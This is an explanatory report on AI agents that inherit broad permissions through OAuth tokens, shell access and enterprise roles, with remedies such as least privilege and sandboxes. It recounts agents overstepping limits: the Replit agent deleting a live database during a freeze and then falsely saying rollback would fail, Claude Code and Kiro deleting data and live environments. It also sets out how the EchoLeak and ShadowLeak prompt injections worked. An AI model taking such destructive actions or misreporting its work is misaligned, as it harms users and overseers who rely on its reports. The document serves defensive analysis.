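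OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a more general safeguard. A crawler with no access to users' conversations keeps an index of addresses found on the public web. An agent may fetch an address automatically only if that exact address is in the index. An address containing someone's private details is very unlikely to be in the index, so the agent has to try another site, or the user gets a warning and decides whether to continue. OpenAI rejected a simpler list of trusted sites, partly because a trusted site can redirect a visitor to an untrusted one.

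By March 2026 the safeguard also covered Deep Research. It follows David C's advice to constrain an agent with ordinary code, since it can stop a leak even after an attacker has manipulated the model. It protects only against leaks through the address itself, and OpenAI does not present it as a solution to prompt injection.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Long-lived grants are also a risk when the client behaves as it should. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chatbot for corporate websites. Its customers connected it to their sales and customer records at Salesforce, and some also connected it to their mail. Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole Drift's OAuth tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client notice from the law firm McDermott.

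*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce from August 8 until at least August 18. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. On August 9 they read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected. The thieves had access because they held the chatbot's bearer tokens, not because the chatbot misbehaved.

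### Would narrower or shorter grants have helped?

A defender of OAuth could reply that it already allows narrow scopes, short token lifetimes and revocation, and that these clients and users did not use them. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope possible, and its *Restricted scope verification* tells those whose applications only send occasional mail not to request full mailbox access.

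In Yue's case this reply is mostly right. She had asked for suggestions, and an agent only has to read mail to make them. With `gmail.readonly`, every attempt to trash a message would have failed, regardless of what happened to her instruction. Since gog stores a separate grant for each account, she could have made this inbox read-only and still let the agent archive mail in her other accounts. But to let the agent carry out any suggestions she liked, she would have had to grant `gmail.modify`, which also covers every other message in the inbox.

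Narrower Gmail scopes would not have stopped ShadowLeak. The agent had to read mail to write the report, and the data left through a web request, which needs no Gmail scope. The `gmail.metadata` scope would have prevented the agent from reading the attacker's text, but also the text of every other message. The defense had to control where data could go after the agent had read it. At Drift, narrower scopes could have reduced what each stolen token exposed, but only by excluding data the chatbot didn't need.

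Users often have little control over how much access they grant, because the client's developer chooses which scopes to request. In *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a thread on the forum of the automation tool n8n, a user wanted a read-only connection but had to grant full permission to sign in. Another user explained that n8n's built-in Gmail credential automatically adds `gmail.modify` and `gmail.compose`, and that setting up a custom credential avoids this.

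OpenClaw's *gogcli* (2026), the documentation for gog's September release, lists `gmail.modify` and two settings scopes as the default, along with narrower options such as send-only access. The new default is an improvement because it rules out permanent deletion, but it would still have let the agent move Yue's mail to the trash.

A client can also hold a broad token and limit its own use of it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that determine when ChatGPT may read from a connected account or act in it. These settings do not change the permissions that Google has granted, so the protection depends on OpenAI's software and would not limit someone who stole the token.

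Short token lifetimes help more against theft than against an agent's mistakes. Yue's agent was trashing mail within minutes, and ShadowLeak needed only one session, so a one-hour token was long enough for both. The Drift thieves also had refresh tokens, which let them replace any access token that expired. A time limit on the whole grant might have stopped them. If they took the tokens by the end of June, a grant that expired after 30 days would have been useless to them on August 8.

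Under such a limit, somebody has to approve the connection again every month, which is a nuisance for anyone who wants an agent to work unattended. Google already makes refresh tokens expire after a week for many applications still in testing, and the quickstart guide for gog explains how to avoid that.

Revoking a token depends on someone noticing its misuse. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on August 20, twelve days after the thefts began. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce so that the old tokens would stop working, but did not mention that anyone had stolen them (Krebs on Security, 2025). A victim of ShadowLeak would have had no reason to revoke access.

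Yue did notice in time. She could probably have used her phone to remove gog's access on her Google account page. That would have worked whether or not the agent obeyed her, but it would also have ended any other work the agent was doing in that mailbox. Chen and colleagues note that OAuth's revocation standard cancels one token at a time and doesn't group tokens by task. Unless the application keeps its own record of which tokens belong to which task, Alice cannot cancel the picnic task and leave the rest of her assistant's work running.

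## Shell access: coding agents that run with a developer's rights

Gmail's scopes are broad, but Google checks each call against them. A coding agent on a developer's computer often has no such limit, because it runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do much of their work through a command shell, the program that reads typed commands and runs them.

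### What an agent inherits

Windows, macOS and Linux all attach permissions to user accounts. When Alice starts a program, the running copy (a process) carries her account's identity, and so does every process it starts. This design comes from computers that many people shared, and it keeps Bob's programs out of Alice's files. It does little to protect Alice from programs she starts herself, which have the ambient authority Miller and colleagues described.

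A coding agent that Alice starts also runs under her user account, so the operating system receives the same request whether she types a deletion command or a language model generates it.

So the agent can normally read and change her private documents as well as her code. It can also use the keys she uses to log in to servers, any cloud credentials her tools have saved in files on disk, and her network connection. PocketOS's agent found its token in such a file. An administrator could go through an API's list of calls, but a shell can run any program on the machine and chain several together.

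### Commands that delete at once

Deleting a file in a desktop's graphical file manager usually moves it to a recycle bin. The Unix command `rm` removes the file immediately, and with the options `-rf` it removes a folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt. Railway's dashboard and API differed in a similar way.

Immediate deletion suited the people and scripts that used the shell. People usually knew which directory they were in and had often just listed its contents. Scripts had been tested, and a confirmation prompt from `rm` would have stalled any that ran unattended.

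A coding agent continually writes new shell commands, and a small mistake can change what they delete. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of a command that deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The command listed three project folders and then `~/`, the shell's shorthand for the user's home directory. Docker, which sells container software, describes a November 2025 incident with the same result but a different cause. Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named `~`, and when it tried to remove that folder, the shell replaced `~` with the path of the home directory before passing it to `rm`.

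Because the shell rewrites commands in this way, a filter that checks only a command's text can miss what the command will do. On July 19, 2026, Udaya Kumar P L was using Claude Code to clear a cache on a computer that held archives of the Mythic Society, a heritage organization in Bengaluru, India. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, the agent's command had a placeholder for the cache folder's name inside the wrong kind of quotation marks, so the shell filled it in too early, before it had a value. The resulting command was to empty the whole system instead of one folder. The computer ran Linux inside Windows with the Windows drives attached, so the deletion spread to those drives.

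The agent noticed the deletion and tried to stop it. A safety classifier, a filter that reviews the agent's actions, blocked the agent twice because stopping a running process looked like interference with the user's work. After about four minutes, Udaya shut down the Linux system himself. The society lost roughly 15% of its archive, including the only photographs of some heritage sites.

### Replit's code freeze

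Replit's platform lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing it. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a "code and action freeze".

A code freeze is a period when nobody may change a software company's live system. Employees mostly respect it because they know about it and would have to explain breaking it. A company can also enforce it by setting its deployment system to block changes.

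Lemkin's freeze seems to have had no such enforcement. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that the company was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code, which suggests that Lemkin had no way to switch off the agent's ability to make changes. The freeze was an instruction to the model. The agent still had permission to write to the database, so the database carried out the command.

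Replit could have enforced the freeze by making the agent's database account read-only during it. The deletion would then have failed with an error, however the model interpreted its instructions. The agent also couldn't have made harmless changes to the database until someone restored write access.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without authorization, panicked when queries came back empty, and violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval. As in the PocketOS case, the agent generated this explanation afterward, and the word "panicked" is weak evidence of why it issued the command.

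The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. He suspected the agent had either made up the answer or didn't know about the recovery options. The false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion if he had believed it and given up. He told Fortune he would now challenge such a statement.

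Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. That should prevent a deletion like this one, provided the agent's credential works only on the development database. He also announced improvements to rollback, which help recover data after a deletion. The planning mode would enforce a freeze only if Replit's software withholds the tools for making changes. If the mode only adds an instruction not to use those tools, the agent could still make changes, as it did during Lemkin's freeze.

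### DataTalks.Club and the wrong state file

DataTalks.Club offers online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, lost its production database on February 26, 2026, and explained how in his post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform records what it has created in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` removes everything listed in that file.

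1. Grigorev asked the agent to set up a new website. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create it all again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the agent. He then told it to identify the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file over in an archive so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which he didn't notice.
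4. The agent announced that it would switch to `terraform destroy`. It argued that since Terraform had created the duplicates, Terraform would be the cleaner way to remove them. Grigorev found this logical and let it continue.
5. The old state file listed the production system. Terraform deleted that system's servers, network and database, which held two and a half years of students' work.

The agent misread the boundary between the duplicates and production. Its argument would have been sound with that evening's state file, but with the old file the same command had different targets. The words `terraform destroy` don't show what the command will delete. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that Grigorev knows Terraform well enough to teach it, and even he saw no problem, so asking him to approve that one command would probably not have helped.

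Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to the setup mistake on the new laptop, but an earlier decision also contributed. Against Claude's advice, Grigorev had added the new website's infrastructure to the existing setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. If he had kept the two separate, he would have had less reason to give the agent a file that described production.

The database's automatic snapshots disappeared with it. Grigorev upgraded his support plan to get a quick answer, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot he could not see and used it to restore the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

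Grigorev now stores the state file online, where every computer uses the same copy, and has turned on deletion protection in Terraform and Amazon's cloud. He keeps some backups outside Terraform's control, and an automated job restores a copy of the database every night to check that it works. The agent may no longer run Terraform commands or write Terraform files. It can still help prepare a plan, but Grigorev reviews it and runs the commands himself, so he has lost much of the convenience that led him to use an agent for this work.

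### Two file deletions in autumn 2026

In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus, Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Baude wrote that this happened while he was at lunch, in a post that Карпенко (2026) quotes in Russian translation in *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude*. He recovered the files from Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions.

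The task covered only one set of notes, and it isn't clear how the agent came to go beyond it. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, points out that nobody has disclosed which model Baude used or how it reached his files. The agent may have misunderstood the request or used a faulty command. In its apology, it blamed "my own carelessness", which doesn't establish what went wrong.

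The mechanism is clearer in a developer's report from September, though Cross cautions that nobody has independently verified it. The developer had told Claude Code, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original." According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software for analyzing historical stock-options data, and its tasks included rebuilding a test environment that contained directory junctions, which look like folders in Windows but lead to folders stored elsewhere.

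The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, so its deletion followed them out of the test environment and into the live files. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that a cleanup script written by the agent deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The deletion also ruined the project's Git repository, so the developer could not recover the files' history from it.

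In this case the agent may well have been trying to obey. The folders it deleted appeared to be inside the copy, and it didn't notice that the copy led back to the original at one point. A clearer instruction would have helped little. The cleanup script was technically a fixed program, but an agent can write such a script and immediately run it on live files, before anyone has reviewed or tested it.

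### Accounts, mounts, containers and sandboxes

Operating systems can give an agent fewer permissions than its user has. The oldest way is to run the agent under a separate account. Alice could create one called "agent" and let it write only to her project folder. If the agent then tried to delete her home directory, the operating system would block the deletion. This setup takes some awkward administration, since tools that rely on Alice's settings or keys stop working until she gives the new account its own.

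Running an agent under a separate account protects only the files whose permissions exclude that account. The Mythic Society's deletion command ran under `www-data`, a limited Linux account for web servers, and still reached the Windows drives. Windows may have checked the requests against the Windows user who had started Linux, regardless of which Linux account made them. This is more likely than The CyberSec Guru's suggestion that the command gained administrator rights as it moved through the folders, because a deletion keeps the permissions it started with.

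A mount attaches a drive or folder to a place in the file system. If an administrator makes the mount read-only, programs can read the files there but can't change or delete them through that mount. This suits reference material, or an original project that the agent should copy but not edit. But the agent also can't correct mistakes it finds there, and it can still read any secrets in the files.

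A container gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, which includes only the folders the user attaches. Inside it, `~` normally means the container's own home directory. The CyberSec Guru recommends running agents in short-lived containers with read-only system files and a small temporary storage area. Somebody has to install the necessary tools in the container and decide which folders to attach, and each extra folder weakens the protection.

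SoluTerminal's *Running Claude Code and Codex on Windows* (2026) shows the same trade-off for Linux running inside Windows. By default, an agent there can read everything on the Windows drives that the user can. The guide explains how to detach the drives, which would have kept the Mythic Society's deletion from reaching them. But after detaching them, the user can't easily access her Windows files from Linux, and some Windows tools no longer start from there.

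Current coding agents also come with sandboxes, which apply such limits to the commands an agent runs. In October 2025, Anthropic introduced one for Claude Code that restricts which files commands can change and which internet addresses they can contact. The file limit can prevent a deletion, and the network limit can stop an agent from sending a stranger a key it has read.

Sandboxes can also make an agent more convenient to use, because the user no longer has to approve every harmless command. Anthropic reported that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. But the sandbox was still optional in May 2026, according to gentic.news, so it protected only users who had turned it on.

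Even a user with a sandbox may turn it off when it blocks something the job needs, such as downloading a software package. OpenAI's Codex has a full-access mode for such work. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, some of the users who reported lost files had chosen that mode. One person in the thread had asked Codex to move a cache between drives and reported losing 700 GB. Another was surprised to find no way to make Codex use the recycle bin.

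A setting in an agent's preferences may be weaker than a sandbox. In the Cursor forum thread *More deleting my files*, a commenter recommended a setting that restricts file deletion but warned that it "doesn't always work". A reliable restriction has to apply to the deletion itself, whichever command causes it.

The table shows what each remedy could have done in three of the cases.

| | Deleted home directory on a Mac | Windows junction | DataTalks.Club |
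|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Prevents it | Prevents it if the account cannot change the live files | No help if the account has the same cloud credentials |
| Read-only mount | Protects the folders it covers | Prevents it if it covers the live files | No help |
| Container | Prevents it if the home directory stays outside | Prevents it if the live files stay outside | No help if the cloud credentials are inside |
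| Network limit | No help | No help | Prevents it only by blocking Amazon's cloud, which the job needed |

At DataTalks.Club the data was on Amazon's servers, so the protection had to come from narrower cloud credentials or from Amazon's deletion protection.

These remedies do little for files the agent needs permission to change. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organize his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete only temporary Office files. Docker reports that Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. If the photos were among the files it was supposed to organize, a sandbox that allowed the job would have allowed the deletion too. Sandboxes usually restrict access by folder, while Davidov's limit was by file type. The main protection for files the agent can change is a backup it cannot delete, like Baude's at Dropbox.

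### Counting the incidents

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), published by the data security company Cyera, is one of the larger counts of AI incidents. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, AI safety research, the security press and discussion threads. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. They call the remaining 344 cases verified, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organization without any outside attacker.

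The report's numbers aren't quite consistent. Its three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188. The report also describes the 188 as cases that involved companies' production environments. This description may not cover the same cases as the first, because an agent can damage a production system with or without an attacker.

The most relevant figure for shell access is the 65 incidents of deleted data or code, most of which Halamish and Tokarev attribute to coding agents. The label "agent-inflicted" fits some of their other examples less well, such as the customer records that Sears exposed through a publicly accessible database, because a badly configured database can leak records without an agent doing anything.

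Individual records can also be wrong or out of date. A month after Crane announced that PocketOS's data had been recovered, Halamish and Tokarev wrote that some of it was permanently lost. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes Grigorev's data as lost, though Amazon restored it within a day. Users also sometimes blame the wrong program. One developer accused Claude Code of repeatedly erasing his uncommitted work, but later found that a tool he had built himself was responsible.

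Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp increase from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Without knowing how many people used agents, or for how many tasks, we cannot tell whether each task became riskier. People may also have become more likely to report such failures.

Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) argues that public cases are only a fraction of the total, because companies often miss such failures or keep quiet about them. This is plausible, but Cyera benefits if customers believe it. The report is part of a series promoting the launch of Agent Guardian, Cyera's product for this problem.

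According to Claw Times, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 445 IT and security professionals and found that 53% of organizations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. A survey can reach companies that never publish their incidents, but Zenity, which sells a platform for governing agents, commissioned this one. The figure also doesn't separate agents that broke through an enforced limit from those that, like Replit's, did something their permissions allowed.

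## Enterprise permissions: Microsoft 365 Copilot and Amazon's Kiro

A coding agent on a laptop inherits one developer's permissions, but an agent inside a large company also inherits whatever access administrators, managers and colleagues have granted its user over the years, often for reasons since forgotten. Microsoft 365 Copilot uses an employee's permissions to read company documents, and until May 2025 a flaw called EchoLeak could have let outsiders steal what it read. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro had an engineer's permission to change a live system, and it reportedly tried to fix a problem by deleting the system and rebuilding it.

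### How companies grant access

A company with thousands of employees can't decide file by file what each of them may open, so its administrators group permissions into roles and people into groups. When Alice joins the finance department, an administrator adds her to the "Finance" group, and she can immediately open everything that anyone has shared with it.

Inheritance saves more work. Many companies keep shared documents in Microsoft's SharePoint. Permissions there pass by default from a site to its libraries, folders and files, according to Copilot Consulting, a firm that advises companies on Copilot. If Alice can open a site, she can also open a file that a colleague adds to it next year, unless somebody gives that file its own permissions.

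These shortcuts give people more access than they need, and the excess tends to grow. When Alice moves from finance to sales, she will complain if she can't open the sales files, but she has no reason to ask to be removed from the "Finance" group. Copilot Consulting warns that old groups may still include people who have changed roles and contractors who have left. Other causes on Microsoft's list are sites open to the whole company, sharing options that default to "everyone", and folders whose permissions no longer match their site's.

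Companies split some sensitive actions between two people. For example, one clerk enters an invoice and a different one has to approve the payment. Saltzer and Schroeder called this separation of privilege, and one of their examples was a defense system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people give the correct command. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, and the second clerk may catch the first one's careless mistakes. Software companies often use peer review, in which an engineer can change a live system only after a colleague approves the change.

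### Excess access that nobody used

Suppose a human resources manager saves a list of planned layoffs on a SharePoint site that her predecessor opened to the whole company. Bob in marketing can now open the list, but he has never heard of the site. EPC Group, another consultancy, writes that employees could reach such files only by visiting the site or searching for specific terms, so the difficulty of finding them acted as a security barrier. Bob also has little reason to look, and if he searched for "layoffs", he would know he was prying and might have to explain himself.

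Then the company introduces Copilot, and Bob asks it how his team's budget will change next year. Copilot searches the documents he has permission to open, finds the list, and tells him that the company plans to cut half his team. A determined employee could have found the list with SharePoint's search, but Copilot can show it to people who weren't looking for it.

Microsoft tells customers that "the old method of security through obscurity doesn't cut it" with Copilot. EPC Group, a consultancy, goes further and claims that Copilot finds every needle in the haystack. That is an exaggeration, because Copilot picks out only material that seems relevant to the question. Consultancies also have a financial interest in the cleanup they recommend. The way Copilot searches is enough to establish the basic risk, but the consultancies give no measure of how often a search exposes something harmful.

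### How Copilot uses an employee's permissions

Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When Bob types a question, Copilot first searches Microsoft Graph, the interface to his company's mail, chats and documents. It adds relevant passages to his question, sends the combined text to a language model, and shows him the answer. Microsoft emphasizes that the search covers only what the signed-in user has permission to see. If Bob can't open a file, Copilot can't use it to answer him. A manager with access to more files may get a fuller answer to the same question.

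Copilot therefore broke no access rule when it found the layoffs list. The system checked whether Bob had permission to open the file, and he did. It could not detect that the manager had never meant him to have access.

When Copilot only answers questions, it chooses few actions, so it barely counts as an agent. But unlike a conventional search engine, it can follow instructions in the documents it finds.

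Microsoft suggests several ways to limit what Copilot can find. Administrators can restrict a site to particular groups, even after someone has overshared it, which removes Bob's access along with Copilot's. They can also turn on Restricted SharePoint Search, which limits the sites Copilot may draw on without changing who can open them. Copilot then has narrower access than its user, which is closer to least privilege, but it misses useful documents on the excluded sites. Bob can also still open the layoffs list if he comes across it.

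### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a company's data through Copilot by sending an employee an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is their account of the attack. The email contained instructions worded as if for the employee, so it got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with other material. If it did, the model followed the instructions and picked out sensitive information, and the employee's browser sent that information out of the company in a web request it made automatically while displaying the answer.

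The discoverers called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. In Ravia's account, though, Copilot retrieved the email only when it seemed relevant to something the employee had asked, so an employee who never used Copilot was probably safe. ShadowLeak similarly required its victim to start a Deep Research report. Some press coverage gave the impression that the email worked entirely by itself. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), for example, reports that Copilot scans a user's mail in the background and acts on the message.

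#### What the flaw exposed

The attack could leak any text in the model's context, but an attacker could not simply copy the company's entire document store. According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, that context included the whole chat history, any mail or files that Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organization.

Microsoft argues that permissions limit the damage from such attacks, because an attacker who manipulates Copilot can reach only what the user can. This is true, but permissions protect a company less if it has granted too much access. If the attacker had written to Bob, the layoffs list would still have been within reach. Cleaning up old permissions would have reduced what EchoLeak could expose but would not have stopped the attack, since every employee needs to read some confidential documents.

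Companies also rely on employees to keep what they read to themselves. Permission to open a contract doesn't stop Alice from sending it to a competitor, but she knows she mustn't and could lose her job if she does. Copilot can read what Alice can, but it lacks her discretion. Microsoft compensates by requiring a user to start or approve actions that could send content out, such as sending an email. EchoLeak needed no such approval because the data left while the browser was displaying an answer. Microsoft had anticipated this kind of leak and built several barriers against it, but the researchers got around each one.

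#### Whether it harmed anyone

There is no evidence that criminals used EchoLeak. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected its customers. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports the same from Microsoft's security notice, which described the flaw as critical but already closed. Microsoft runs the service and could search its own records for suspicious requests, but its statement to Goldman doesn't describe such a search. Few victims would have noticed a theft themselves, partly because the email could tell Copilot not to mention it as a source.

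*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. "Real-world" is fair only in the sense that the attack worked on a product companies were using, not that anyone used it in an actual theft.

GCVE (2025), a public record of the vulnerability, lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft and the database's staff agreed that the attack is easy, needs no account and seriously compromises confidentiality. Their scores differ partly because Microsoft judged that the flaw let an attacker affect systems beyond the vulnerable one, and the database's staff judged that it did not. The disagreement makes sense because the attacker never broke into the mail or document systems. Those systems released the data to Copilot based on the employee's permissions.

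#### What Microsoft fixed

Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April 2025 but found related problems in May. He thought five months in total was a very long time, and attributed it partly to the time needed to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new kind of flaw to them. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft finished the repair on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Security disclosed the flaw publicly on June 11.

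Aim Security gave conflicting answers about whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as the researchers knew, no setting would have prevented the attack. In its FAQ, however, the company says organizations can configure Copilot to ignore email from outside. Microsoft may have added that setting when it fixed the flaw, since Reddy and Gujral write that its patches reportedly introduced options to restrict the use of outside messages. Ignoring outside email makes Copilot less useful to people who mostly answer customers.

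Ravia proposes a more general rule based on least privilege. Email from outside the organization has low privilege, so it should not be able to make the model use internal data. He compares Copilot to a Unix program that runs with its owner's permissions no matter who starts it, which is a common form of the confused deputy.

This rule would have stopped EchoLeak, but it is too strict if taken literally. When a customer asks about an order, Alice may want Copilot to look up the order and draft a reply. The customer's email then has to influence which internal records Copilot reads. A workable version would let outside text describe what the sender wants, while Alice's request determines which records Copilot may use and where the answer may go. Ordinary code can enforce the limit on destinations, but it is harder to keep the sender's text from influencing a model that reads everything as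 one stream. Gruss called this mixing of trusted and untrusted data "the basic design flaw".

Microsoft has since fixed other Copilot flaws that could disclose information. *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* describes one that Microsoft had already fully mitigated, and the company published a similar notice for CVE-2026-42824. Microsoft classed both flaws as failures to neutralize special elements in text that passes through the system, which puts them in the same broad family as EchoLeak.

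### Kiro and the AWS interruption

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, launched the coding agent Kiro in July 2025 and also uses it internally. Kiro had permission to change things, whereas EchoLeak concerned permission to read, and Kiro's case involved no attacker.

The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026) reports that AWS engineers let Kiro make certain changes to a system in mid-December. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", which probably means the servers and settings on which a service runs. Engineers often rebuild a test environment because this can be quicker than finding the fault, but when they rebuild a live one, customers can lose access to the service until the work is finished. In this case the interruption lasted 13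 hours.

The system was AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to see their cloud spending. Amazon replied that the interruption affected only this service, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It blamed a misconfigured role and wrote that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

#### Which permissions the agent had

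Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the operator's permissions. Amazon said the engineer in this case had "broader permissions than expected". Kiro therefore seems to have had all the engineer's permissions, including some the engineer was not supposed to have. Amazon's public reply doesn't list what the engineer's role allowed, so outsiders cannot tell which permissions were excessive or how long they had gone unnoticed.

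The Financial Times reports that AWS would normally have required a second person to approve the change, but that the engineers involved did not need this approval. The article does not explain why. The misconfigured role may have let them bypass the usual review, or the review may have been a custom that no system enforced.

According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, an AWS spokesperson said that Kiro also asks for authorization before any action by default, and that users configure which actions it may take. Either the engineer approved the deletion, or someone had set Kiro not to ask. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which makes it more likely that nobody approved the individual steps. Even with the default setting, Kiro would have asked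 the engineer who was already using it, so that engineer's approval could not replace a colleague's review.

#### Whether the accounts conflict

The Financial Times and Amazon agree on more than the tone of Amazon's reply suggests.

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| The agent's part | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | A coincidence that AI tools were involved |
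| Permissions | The agent had the operator's | The engineer's were broader than expected |
| Second approval | Normally required, but not for these engineers | Made peer review mandatory afterward |
| Other incident | An earlier outage at AWS involving another AI tool | Did not affect AWS |

The Financial Times and Amazon contradict each other about the other incident. The Financial Times wrote that AWS had suffered at least two outages involving its AI tools, and three employees linked the earlier one to Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers. Amazon replied in writing that the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened, but elsewhere in Amazon.

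The disagreement about the December interruption is mainly over what to call its cause. Amazon's explanation is sound but incomplete. A properly limited role would have blocked the deletion, whether a person, a script or an agent requested it. People also make such mistakes, as when the Railway customer deleted the wrong volume.

But an overly broad role does no harm until somebody uses it. The engineer might have held those permissions for years without deleting a live environment, just as Bob had access to the layoffs list without reading it. The published evidence isn't enough to tell whether that is what happened here. If it is, the misconfigured role made the interruption possible and the agent's choice caused it, so "user error" is only part of the explanation.

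Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Checking this would require knowing how many changes people and agents each made and how many of each went wrong, but Amazon did not include those figures in its reply. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that clears the product. Some Amazon employees told the Financial Times that they doubted AI tools were useful for most of their work, so the newspaper's sources may not have been neutral either.

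The Decoder finds it hard to reconcile Amazon's claim of user error with the safeguards the company added afterward. This objection is weak because peer review is a standard remedy for human error, and Amazon would have had reason to introduce it whether or not user error was the cause.

#### What Amazon changed

Amazon announced staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. It is also unclear whether the peer reviews only an engineer's access to the live system or each change made with it. If a colleague approves only the access, expecting a small repair, an agent could still use it to delete an environment. A colleague who had to approve each change would see the deletion before it happened, but the agent would have to wait for a person every time.

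Two-person rules also need to define who counts as the second person. When Kiro works under Alice's account, the review system treats its changes as hers, and somebody else has to approve them. If Kiro has its own account, the system may accept Alice as the second person for a change she asked it to make. The log would then show two names, although only one person had considered the change. AWS previewed separate identities for agents in December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. Companies that adopt them will have to decide whether an agent and its user count as one party or two.

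Outages at Amazon's online store in March 2026 raised the question of approval again. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon had four serious incidents in one week and that an internal document linked them to the company's use of AI before someone deleted the passage. Amazon responded that AI had written none of the code and that only one incident had involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

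Limiting the tool's permissions could not have prevented this error, because the engineer made the change. Amazon wrote that its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have, so narrower permissions for the engineer might have helped. A reviewer who did not rely on the same wiki might also have caught the mistake. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. This is compatible with the peer review that AWS introduced after December, which applies to production access whether or not the work was done with AI.

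### Surveys of agents' access

Companies rarely explain an incident in as much detail as Amazon did, and the Cloud Security Alliance's survey doesn't measure how often agents have too much access. About half of the organizations surveyed had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, but a company can give an agent far too much access for years without the agent ever using it. Respondents could also disagree about whether to count a case like Kiro's, in which the role itself allowed more than the company had intended.

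A company could measure excess access more directly by comparing the permissions it has granted an agent with those the agent has used over several months. But an unused permission is not necessarily excess, because the agent may need it later.

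## Industrial protocols: agents that can send commands to machines

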